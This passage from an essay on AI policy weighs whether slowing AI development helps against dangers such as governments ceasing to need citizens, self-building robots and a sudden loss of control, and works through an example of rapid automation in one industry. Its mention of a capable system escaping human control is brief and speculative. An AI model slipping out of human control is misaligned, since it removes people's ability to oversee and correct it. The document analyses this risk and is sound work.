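This second argument is persuasive for most of the dangers considered here. Governments could stop needing citizens whether AI took two years or twenty to become a cheaper workforce. Robots that could build robots could compete with people just as well if engineers had developed them slowly. Even the sudden route to losing control requires only that some system becomes capable enough, however it got there.

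But extra time is more valuable than the first argument implies. OpenAI found and fixed several previously unknown flaws during an 11-day pause, while legislatures often need years to pass a law and more years to enforce it. Five extra years could include two American presidential elections and several generations of safety tests. Davidson's hope that people will respond to gradual disempowerment as they see it happening also depends on their having years to see it. Smith accepts that a slowdown could help safety research if progress is steady, so his case against a slowdown is strong only if an explosion is coming and would be too fast for anyone to follow.

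Smith adds that the economy may change in bursts even if AI improves smoothly, because companies tend to ignore a new technology until it becomes worth using and then adopt it quickly. Suppose an industry makes up 3 per cent of the economy, and within three years AI doubles its output while replacing most of its workers. The extra output adds only about one percentage point a year to national growth, and only while the change lasts. This might not stand out in the national figures, but the workers would have three years to find other work. If AI became worth using in many industries at about the same time, governments could face a sudden crisis without any explosion in AI research.
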